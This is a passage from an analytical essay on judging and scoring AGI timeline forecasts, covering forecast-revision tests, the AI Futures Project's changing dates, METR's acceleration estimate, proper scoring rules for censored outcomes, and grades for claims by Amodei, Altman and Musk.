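| AGI in 2027 | 20% | 36%, 100% | 0.4096 |
| AGI in 2028 | 16% | 36%, 20%, 100% | 0.6656 |
| No AGI by the end of 2028 | 64% | 36%, 20%, 0% | 0.0656 |

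Weighting each movement by its probability gives 0.0819 + 0.1065 + 0.0420, or 0.2304 again. No uncertainty remains by the end of 2028, so the two quantities match, but only on average. In the most likely case, the forecaster moves much less than 0.2304, which is not a sign of stubbornness.

Someone whose forecast goes from 50% to 80%, then to 40%, 75% and 45%, has a movement of 0.46 but ends up almost as uncertain as at the start. If many of their forecasts look like that, they are overreacting. Augenblick and Rabin found milder overreaction in a tournament where more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average the forecasters moved 20% more than they should have, and those who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

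The test needs probabilities for a fixed event. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values alone can't reveal irrationality, because for any such series there is some process that would make it likely. Median dates have the same problem. A jump from 2035 to 2028 might reflect a large change of view or a small one, depending on how widely the forecaster had spread the probability across years. The test therefore can't be used on Hassabis or Musk until they give probabilities.

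### The AI Futures Project turns round

The AI Futures Project gives numerical forecasts, which have changed direction twice in two years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since late 2022. It moved to 2028 in February 2025, to the end of 2029 that August and to December 2030 by January 2026, according to the project's own history. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025.

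They gave reasons for most of these changes. In February 2025, Kokotajlo credited an argument by Lifland and a colleague about the gap between benchmarks and real work. He suspected that he had been receptive to it because the gains from training larger models had slowed. The August change followed a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought AI might by then complete eight-hour software tasks half the time, but that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and, later, early results from its replacement. By November 2025, Kokotajlo was also saying that events were somewhat behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

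In 2026 the dates came forward again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, barely changed the dates. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised them much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown, whereas in August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of that before 2029. They also now gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything, roughly their meaning of AGI, before 2028.

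Their main evidence was METR's report on Anthropic, based on an 11-week investigation. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) describes how METR combined many test results into one score and found that it had been rising by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, though other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this. METR also gave what it explicitly called a guess, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times.

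Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. If the result is correct, people should revise their forecasts a lot. An example with invented numbers is a forecaster who had 10% confidence in a faster model that gave the result a 40% chance. The Bayes factor is 40/4, or 10, and confidence in the faster model rises to 53%. But if there was also a 15% chance (again invented) that METR would have reported such a speed-up even if there had been none, the report had a probability of 49% on the faster model and 18% on the slower one. The factor then drops to 2.7, and confidence rises only to 23%. Much of the disagreement over how far to revise is about how likely such a false report was, and the omitted evidence would help to settle it.

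Most of the other methods Lifland and colleagues used also pointed to 2027. For example, extrapolating from what Anthropic had published about automating its own research gave late 2027, while extrapolating from self-reported productivity gains gave mid-2028. These methods are less independent than they look, because several use data about one company.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that people are updating too quickly. Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer largely confirming METR's findings, and now thinks that more computing power for experiments may account for part of the speed-up. The stronger objection is that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, not whether an automated researcher would soon lead to AI that beats experts at everything. People who predict late dates mostly doubt that later step, since data from outside AI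 research may be slow to collect. This objection seems right, and it suggests that the group's forecast for automated research should have moved more than its forecast for AGI.

### What a few revisions can establish

Many other people reconsidered their dates after METR's report, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers several of them. The same month, *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, and cited the same kind of evidence, that AI is speeding up research. Revisions that share a source shouldn't count as separate confirmations of it.

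A reader can still work out how strong the evidence must be to justify a large revision. Suppose a forecaster moves the median date for superhuman AI from 2031 to 2028. If the waiting time from November 2026 is log-normal with a spread σ of 1, the chance of superhuman AI by the end of 2028 rises from about 22% to 61%. Justifying that rise requires a Bayes factor of about 5.5, meaning the new evidence is about 5.5 times as likely if such AI arrives by then as if it doesn't. If the forecaster thinks the evidence is only about twice as likely, the chance should rise only to 36%.

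We can learn little about the AI Futures Project's revisions from Augenblick and Rabin's test. Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 was roughly 55% in January 2025, 39% that April, 20% in January 2026 and 50% in November. The first three figures come from fitting curves to his medians, and the last is the middle of the group's range. His movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.16² + 0.19² + 0.30², or about 0.15, and he is as uncertain as when he started. Movement without a fall in uncertainty can be a sign of overreaction, but the amount here is too small to show it. A rational forecaster at 50% expects another 0.25 of movement before the question resolves, which would bring the total to about 0.40. That is more than the 0.25 expected at the outset, but totals that high are quite ordinary. For a forecaster who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin think movement would have to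 exceed about 1.3 before a single question could show irrationality with 95% confidence, which would take fifteen changes of 30 points each.

Comparing movement with the fall in uncertainty can't tell us anything about the November revision by itself, because Kokotajlo's August forecast for the automated researcher was 50%. The two are equal for any move from 50%. A move to 80%, for example, gives 0.09 for both.

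In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people in experiments and in betting and financial markets overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are like other people, the small changes of 2025, some of them prompted by a conversation or an argument, deserve at least as much suspicion as the large one of November 2026. But this is only a weak hint, because the finding is about averages and can't show which of these forecasters went wrong.

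A proper test would need many more forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test on a set of forecasts whose total movement is below 3. At Kokotajlo's rate of 0.15 per question in two years, reaching 3 would take about twenty fairly independent questions.

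## Scoring a set of predictions

A scorer needs many probabilities to test whether a forecaster revises sensibly, and many outcomes to test whether the forecaster is accurate. It's best to choose the claims first, then write a rule for settling each one, have two people grade them without knowing who made them, apply a scoring rule, and compare the result with a baseline. The scorer should decide everything except the grades before looking at any outcomes. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* points out that anyone who already knows the results can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer.

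### Choosing the claims

The rule for including a claim must not depend on whether the claim came true. For example, it would be adequate to include every claim about AI with a deadline before 2027 that the heads of five named companies made on the record in 2024 and 2025, though applying this rule means reading a lot of interviews.

Scoring is easier for the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, because the predictions are its own. It publishes about ten each year, grades them in the next edition and never edits the wording. By 2026 it had graded 69, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the whole set was public before the outcomes, we can calculate a real success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

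Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, a timeline with a cut-off of 28 August 2026, can't be used to calculate a miss rate because it includes only failed predictions. It lists 29 people with one missed deadline each, 12 of whom made their listed claims in 2016 or later. The headline, which says that "12 of 29 named forecasters" set deadlines in the last ten years that passed unmet, could be misread as giving a miss rate of 41%. If one group of executives made 40 claims and missed 12, and another made 400 and missed 12, their miss rates would be 30% and 3%, but they would fill the same number of rows. Keenable warns that the list is not exhaustive, but even a complete list of misses would not give a miss rate.

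Some of the patterns in the list may also arise because Keenable included only predictions whose deadlines had passed by August 2026. A claim from 2016 could have had a deadline ten years away, but one from January 2025 could have had at most 20 months. The list would therefore show the shrinking deadlines that Keenable observes even if executives had not changed their habits. The rule also partly explains why only two of the 44 statements in a longer version were too pessimistic, because someone who says "not for decades" has set no deadline that could have passed by then.

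In that longer version, Keenable counted every statement instead of one per person, which gave 44 misses by 30 people. Musk's share rose from one row in 29 to six in 44. Counting by person stops one talkative executive from dominating the results. Counting by statement shows who keeps missing, but some of the 44 statements overlap or revise earlier ones. Either unit is defensible if the scorer picks it beforehand. Including Legg is harder to defend, because his forecast was a probability distribution and Keenable graded its early tail, a period that usually passes without the event.

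A list of predictions can also be biased towards hits, because a claim that something will happen by a deadline can come true early but can't fail until the deadline passes. Metaculus describes a ten-year tournament with 100 questions, each asking whether an event will happen before the end and each with a 20% chance of a yes. After one year, about two questions have resolved, all as yes, so a forecaster who said 50% to everything is ahead of one who correctly said 20%. Waiting until each claim's original deadline to score it, even if it came true years earlier, avoids this bias.

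### Settling the claims

The AI Forecast Ledger usefully publishes a grading rule for each claim, along with links to dated evidence and a history of changes to the verdict. It rightly doesn't count claims that are merely "on track", because "on track" is the grader's own forecast.

A scoring rule can test a different claim from the original prediction, even when the rule is published. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. The ledger scores this prediction by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not, and the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, so the ledger records a miss. That evidence is relevant to Hinton's advice about training, but he forecast that deep learning would do the work better. Testing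 that forecast would require comparing how accurately people and machines read scans.

The graders should see the claim, the rule and the evidence, but not the speaker's name. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the ledger's verdicts blind. Musk's AI company makes Grok, and one of the settled claims is his, so Grok's check of that claim would be much stronger evidence if the model could not tell who made it. Famous quotations are hard to disguise, though rewriting them in neutral words helps.

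Having two people grade the claims separately also helps test how clear the rules are. Suppose they agree on 26 of 30 claims, and each grades half the claims as true. They would agree on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance and perfect agreement they closed, which here is (26/30 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 73%. If kappa is much lower, the scorer should rewrite the rules and have the claims graded again, because averaging the grades would only hide the problem.

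Partial credit gives graders the most freedom. The State of AI Report graded its own ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its score is 20% if the partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The report advises readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. Another useful precaution is to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does in grading an essay that predicted AGI by 2027.

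### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score or the logarithmic score, forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Simply awarding them the probability they gave to whatever happened lacks this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a die. A forecaster who knows that a six has a one-in-six chance would average 0.72 by honestly saying 17%, but 0.80 by saying 5%.

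The Brier score for a yes-or-no claim is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. The log score is −ln p, with p now the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Both are penalties here, so lower is better. (Metaculus reverses the sign of the log score.)

| Probability given to the claim | Brier, if true | Brier, if false | Log, if true | Log, if false |
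|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

Somebody who believes a claim is 80% likely and says so expects a Brier score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16. Saying either 60% or 100% would raise the expected penalty to 0.20. After one year of the ten-year tournament, the forecaster who said 50% has an average Brier score of 0.25, and the one who said 20% has 0.64. At the end, when 20 events have happened and 80 haven't, their averages are 0.25 and 0.16, so the better forecaster, who said 20%, wins.

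The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them. If 2030 ends without AGI, forecaster A, who gave that outcome 50%, has a log score of 0.69, and forecaster B, who gave it 10%, has 2.30. The difference is 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5, because A gave the outcome five times the probability that B did.

The log and Brier scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. If a scorer read Anthropic's "will be built during this Administration" as 100% and the deadline passed without powerful AI, the log penalty would be infinite, and no number of later successes could offset it. Metaculus avoids this by limiting yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%. The Brier score seems safer for probabilities that a scorer has derived from words. Nobody can tell from an executive's sentence whether the executive meant 99% or 99.9%, but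 that choice changes the penalty for a miss by 2.3 on the log score and by only 0.02 on the Brier score.

### Scoring a whole distribution of dates

A forecast of an arrival date contains a yes-or-no forecast for every possible deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − o(s))² ds

Here F(s) is the forecast probability that the event happens by date s, and o(s) is 0 before it happens and 1 from then on. If time is measured in years, the score is also in years.

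Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to the start of 2028 and the start of 2032, and the event happens at the start of 2030. For the first two years F is 0.5 and o is 0, which adds 2 × 0.25. For the next two, F is still 0.5 but o is 1, which adds another 2 × 0.25. The score is 1.0 year. A forecaster certain of the start of 2028 would score 2.0, because the CRPS of a single date is its error in years. The score rewards both sharpness and calibration, since a narrow forecast scores better than a wide one if it is in the right place and worse if it is not.

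The CRPS also gives partial credit for being nearly right, unlike the log score, which uses only the probability density at the date the event occurred. A forecaster who was certain of March 2029 would get an infinite log penalty if AGI arrived in April 2029, but a CRPS of about 0.1.

If a forecast gives some probability to "never" and AGI then arrives, its score grows without limit. With 15% on "never", for example, every later year adds 0.15², or 0.0225. The scorer therefore has to stop the integral at some date, and the date of scoring is the natural choice.

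### Scoring an event that has not happened yet

At the end of 2026, most predicted AGI dates are still in the future. Scoring AI predictions only on milestones that have already arrived would reward executives for predicting dates that are too early. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) demonstrate this bias in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and five forecasters, one of whom had the most information and used it correctly. When they scored only the products that had failed within four months, about 21% of the total, that forecaster lost to one who had the same information but systematically predicted failures too early.

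They address this by also scoring forecasts when the event has not happened yet. Statisticians call this outcome censored, because only a lower limit on the date is known. The log score is then −ln(1 − F(today)), where 1 − F(today) is the probability the forecaster gave to the event not having happened by today. The CRPS uses its usual formula but integrates only up to today.

The three invented forecasters from the discussion of two-peaked forecasts, A, B and C, gave AGI a 50%, 90% and 10% chance of arriving in 2027–2030, each spread evenly over those years. A put its other 50% on 2036–2065. A's cumulative probability s years after the start of 2027 is 0.125s, which reaches 0.5 at the end of 2030. If AGI has not arrived by then, A's score is the integral of (0.125s)² from 0 to 4, or 0.33 years.

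| What happens | Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by the end of 2028, scored then | Log | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| | CRPS | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| No AGI by the end of 2030, scored then | Log | 0.69 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| | CRPS | 0.33 | 1.08 | 0.01 |
| AGI at the end of 2028, scored at the end of 2030 | Log | 2.08 | 1.49 | 3.69 |
| | CRPS | 0.83 | 0.38 | 1.71 |

The log scores in the last two rows use the density per year, such as 0.125 for A. C leads as long as AGI hasn't arrived, but an arrival at the end of 2028 would put C last on both scores.

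The integral has to stop at the scoring date even for events that have happened. An earlier method, the survival-CRPS, stopped it only for events that hadn't. Under that method, the late peak would add a further 3.75 years to A's penalty if AGI arrived at the end of 2028, but nothing if AGI had not arrived by the scoring date. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) shows that the best strategy under the survival-CRPS is to pretend to be certain that the event will have happened by the cut-off. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, the survival-CRPS also ranked the forecaster with the early bias first.

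Single yes-or-no claims are simpler to score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) applies the usual Brier score to claims whose deadlines fall before the cut-off, while claims with later deadlines add nothing to the total. A claim that AGI will arrive by 2030 therefore has no Brier score in 2026 unless AGI has already arrived. Even then, the scorer should wait until the deadline, for the reason the ten-year tournament illustrates.

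When a speaker gives only one date, a scorer can treat it as a median and grade it by its error in years, with both the forecast and the outcome capped at the scoring date. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, a median of the end of 2028 has an error of two years so far, and a median of 2035 has no error yet. A mode can't be graded fairly because no scoring rule makes the speaker's true mode the best answer to give. So when a company head says "my best guess is 2028", a scorer can grade the date fairly only under the strict reading, which treats 2028 as the median.

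### What to compare a score with

A Brier score of 0.2 means little without knowing what an uninformed forecaster would have scored on the same claims. The usual baseline is to say 50% every time, which always scores 0.25. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an older review, found that the site's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI scored 0.207, which is 17% better than the baseline. On questions with numerical answers, the forecasts had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) of 0.096, which is 44% better than the baseline's 0.172.

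Saying 50% every time is too easy a baseline for bold claims, because most bold claims fail. If 20% of a set of claims come true, someone who gave each a 20% probability would score 0.16, and a forecaster who scored 0.207 would have done worse, despite beating the 50% baseline. The State of AI Report argues in its own defence that a hit rate of about half is better than it looks, because it predicts unusual events. That may be true, but nobody can check it without an estimate of how unusual the events were. The best baseline is probably an informed outsider who gives a probability for each claim on the day the executive makes it.

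Comparing two executives is harder, since they rarely predict the same things. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* notes that ordinary Brier scores don't work for ranking forecasters who answer different questions. An executive who predicts only the next product release will score better than one who predicts AGI. Metaculus compares two forecasters only on questions both answered. Executives would often have no such questions in common, so it's more practical to compare each with the outsider's baseline on their own claims.

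Forecasters can be compared more fairly when they all answer the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on 421 people who forecast the same set of measures for the end of 2025. The median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (40% against 40.7%), but too low for the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies ($16 billion against $30.4 billion). People who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later, so the comparison didn't show which group to believe about AGI. One reason is that people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about what those scores mean for AGI.

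### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows calibration. The scorer groups claims by stated probability, then plots each group's stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share that came true on the vertical axis. If the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that a smaller share came true than the forecaster's stated probability, which is overconfidence if that probability is above 50%. The following points are for an invented forecaster with 60 independent claims.

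| Stated probability | Claims | Came true | Share | Chance of so few if well calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 41% |
| 70% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 11% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 1% |

All three points lie below the diagonal, but only the last is far enough below it to mean much by itself. Diagrams often omit the information in the final column, and without it readers will mistake noise for patterns.

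When the probabilities come from words, the scorer needs two calibration diagrams, one for a generous reading of the words and one for a strict reading. Suppose an executive calls 20 things "likely" and 14 of them, or 70%, happen. If "likely" is read generously as 55%, the point is above the diagonal and the executive looks underconfident. The executive looks overconfident if it is read strictly as 85%.

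### How many claims it takes

Suppose a forecaster claims to be right 80% of the time, and a sceptic thinks the true figure is 60%. A standard test is designed to have a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the forecaster's claim and an 80% chance of rejecting it if the sceptic is right. This takes about 29 independent predictions, and the test rejects the claim if 19 or fewer come true. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time would score that low about 5% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time would do so about 79% of the time.

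By 4 September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 claims, with one hit. The hit rate is 20%, but with so few settled claims, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 72%. The site also tracks the "loudest" predictions, which may be less reliable than quieter ones by the same people. The hit was one side of a bet, which a person can sensibly take at good odds even if they think the event is unlikely.

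Even that interval is too narrow, because three of the four misses were claims about what AI would achieve by 2025, and all three depended on fast progress. If every pair of claims in a set of n has the same correlation r, the set carries about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent claims. With a correlation of 0.2, 29 claims are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under five, so collecting more claims of the same kind hardly helps. A scorer needs claims that can fail for different reasons, such as claims about revenue, test scores and regulation.

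Metaculus handles correlation by giving related questions less weight. In a group of N logically related questions, each has a weight of log₂(N + 1) / (N + 1). If an executive gives probabilities for AGI by 2027, by 2028 and by 2029, each has a weight of 0.5, so together they count as 1.5 claims. Metaculus admits that the formula is a matter of judgement, but it is better than counting them as three separate claims. When Metaculus applied such weights to a tournament for forecasting bots, one bot fell from 18th place to 36th, although it had answered more than 100 questions. Metaculus took shifts like that as a sign of how much noise remains even in a long record.

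Testing many people also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a scorer applies the 5% test to 20 executives who all predict as well as they claim, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail by bad luck, and press coverage would focus on that failure. The scorer should either name the person to test in advance or require much stronger evidence.

### Late or wrong

All-or-nothing grading treats a prediction that came true a month late like one that never came true. The State of AI Report found that its own misses had more to do with timing than direction, but it still counts them as misses because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Keenable takes the same position. Other graders are more forgiving. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concludes that Amodei's claim about AI writing 90% of code was mostly too simple, while the AI Forecast Ledger records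 it as a miss.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead scores the group's own scenario by the pace of progress. A multiplier of 1 means that progress is as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. In February 2026 the overall figure was about 65%. This is more useful than a count of hits for adjusting the remaining dates. If a scenario puts an event 24 months away and progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, the event should come after about 37 months.

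But the result depends heavily on how the predictions are combined. Averaging within categories first gave 58–66%, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. By August, AI Futures Project put the pace at roughly 70–90%, but it had also dropped some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those had been far off, so some of the increase may come from the changed sample. The group disclosed all this, and old predictions do become less informative, but a scorer should decide which predictions to drop before seeing the results.

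How serious a delay is also depends on how far ahead the forecast was made. The scenario, published in April 2025, predicted that a leading AI company would reach a valuation of $500 billion that June, and OpenAI reached it by October. That was about four months late, so the wait was about three times as long as predicted. For a forecast made ten years ahead, a four-month delay would be an excellent result. A scorer should therefore report the delay together with the original waiting time.

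A prediction that still hasn't come true has no final delay, so averaging the delays of only those that eventually did would leave out the worst cases. It seems best to publish the grade at the deadline along with the delay, or a lower limit such as "at least 14 months" if the prediction is still pending. When the speaker has given a full distribution, the CRPS is a reasonable compromise because its penalty grows with the delay.

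### Overconfidence that shows before the outcome

A scorer can sometimes detect overconfidence before any outcome is known. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers about 30 questions on the state of AI in 2027 and 2030. Readers were asked to give the probability of an event for half the questions and, for the rest, a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One of the range questions was about the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a well-known programming contest.

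Carlini (2025) looked at the answers the following February and found that the ranges for that question were so narrow and scattered that at most half could contain the result, whatever it was. If each range had a 90% chance of being right, about 90% of them should be right on average, so the readers as a group had to be overconfident. This differs from the case of fifty chief executives who all give 70% to the same claim, because one outcome would make them all right. Carlini saw the same overconfidence across the survey, among people who expected AGI soon and people who thought language models would never be useful.

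The readers could have given less precise answers, even "0% to 100%". Under the interval score, another of the proper rules that Taggart and colleagues discuss, the penalty for a 90% range is 5% of its width plus the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. The full range always receives a penalty of 5. A range of 60% to 80% receives a penalty of 1 if the outcome lies inside it, but 20 if the AI beats 99% of the participants.

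The test can't show which of Carlini's readers were overconfident. Those readers were not company heads, but the test would also work on company heads who gave 90% ranges for the same event. If one said 2026–2027, another 2028–2029 and a third 2031–2035, at most one could be right, so their average chance of being right would be no more than a third. They would have to agree on a definition of AGI first, because otherwise all three ranges could be correct.

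## How predictions by AI company leaders have turned out

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". By 1985 no machine came close. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes both claims. The archive includes only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it shows that overconfident dates have a long history but not how common they were.

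Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied a wider sample of 95 predicted dates for human-level AI, going back to the 1950s, and reduced each prediction to a single year. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 they classed as non-expert. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts added nothing to forecasts of AI dates.

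That conclusion rests on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala thought a column marked experts, when it recorded how each person had arrived at a date. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups as a result. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. When Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the speaker's field, the groups no longer looked alike.

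| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers and measure only what people expected, not who was right. Even so, people working specifically on AGI expected it much sooner than other AI researchers did, as company leaders do today. Self-selection could explain both differences.

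### Three recent claims

The AI Forecast Ledger has settled one claim each by Amodei, Altman and Musk and records all three as misses. The original wording of the claims supports that verdict better in some cases than in others.

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in "3 to 6 months" and essentially all of it within a year. Six months later, AI was far short of 90% at most companies. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) puts AI's share at just over 30% of new code at Google and 20–30% of code at Microsoft. Amodei later gave a figure of 70–80% for Anthropic, but that was for code written with AI's help, which is a looser measure.

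Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to measure it. The blogger jessicata, who grades AI predictions every year, called the claim "false in the relevant sense" and rejected counting lines, because a simple script can produce any number of them. A commenter replied that lines are a natural measure of code, but that Amodei had been talking about jobs and probably meant economically useful code. The commenter also thought Amodei was probably wrong.

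Whose code is counted matters more in judging what happened next. Axios reported that by late January 2026, AI was doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. If Amodei meant his own company, his prediction came true after about ten months instead of six; for the whole software industry it took longer, though how much longer is hard to measure. He also predicted that AI would write essentially all code by March 2026, and the January figure suggests this was nearly true at Anthropic.

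Even a correct claim about the amount of code may be weak evidence about jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October report of a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

Altman's claim was much weaker. Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes him saying in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The ledger shortens this to "AI agents join the workforce in 2025", omitting the "may". If "may" means "might", it implies a probability of 5% on a generous reading and 40% on a strict one. On either reading, a year without such agents was the more likely outcome and would count only slightly against him.

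The prediction could fairly be judged partly true, at most. A handful of agents could count as the "first", and by the end of 2025 AI was doing most of the programming at Anthropic. The part about companies' output is more doubtful. People were using AI for only about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, and the later study of coding agents suggests that heavy use doesn't necessarily change what a company ships.

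Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". jessicata graded this "mostly false", adding that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to judge. In 2025, AI was better than nearly everyone at some tasks and worse than most people at others. Since then it has arguably passed the best humans in mathematics, but that alone doesn't make it smarter than any single human. Musk said in 2025 that this would happen by the end of 2026 "for sure".

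| Claim | Assumed probability | At the deadline | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | 55–85% | False | True at Anthropic by January 2026 |
| Altman: agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output in 2025 | 5–40% | Partly true at most | Effect on output still in doubt |
| Musk: AI "probably" smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | 55–85% | False | Arguably true in mathematics |

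The probabilities are a scorer's estimates because none of the three men gave any. Amodei introduced his claim with "I think", a mild hedge, so the table gives it the same probability as "I expect it".

If all three predictions count as misses, the three men either made serious mistakes or had ordinary bad luck, depending on how much confidence their words expressed. If the claims were independent, a well-calibrated group would get all three wrong only 1.4% of the time on the strict reading (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.6), but 19% of the time on the generous one. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.54 on the strict reading and 0.20 on the generous one. Assigning 50% to every claim would have scored 0.25, so the predictions did better than that only on the generous reading.

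### Todd's comparison

Todd (2026) judges company leaders much more favourably in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared about 18 months of progress, up to October 2026, with forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, but only slightly. He writes that a reader would have done "pretty well" by assuming that whatever leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

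Most of his numbers for the other groups come from LEAP, a panel in which the Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions. He joined it in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
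| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd predicted higher scores on the two tests than most of the panel did, so the typical panellist was even further off. He had expected FrontierMath to reach 97% only in 2030. He says he was wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and, in early 2025, he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He says he also overlooked that, on a steady logarithmic trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

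He graded several of these forecasts about two months before they fell due. This favours finding that people expected progress to be too slow, because a forecast can be proved too low before its deadline but not too high. For example, he thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. The early grading matters little for the test scores, where the gaps between forecast and result are far too large for two more months to change the finding.

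Insiders and outsiders both predict revenue, so it is a useful check on his ranking. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was too low. In October 2026, AI Forecast Ledger linked to a report that OpenAI's revenue was running $20 billion below earlier projections. If those projections were OpenAI's own, the insiders' forecast was too high, and both errors are in the direction his ranking implies.

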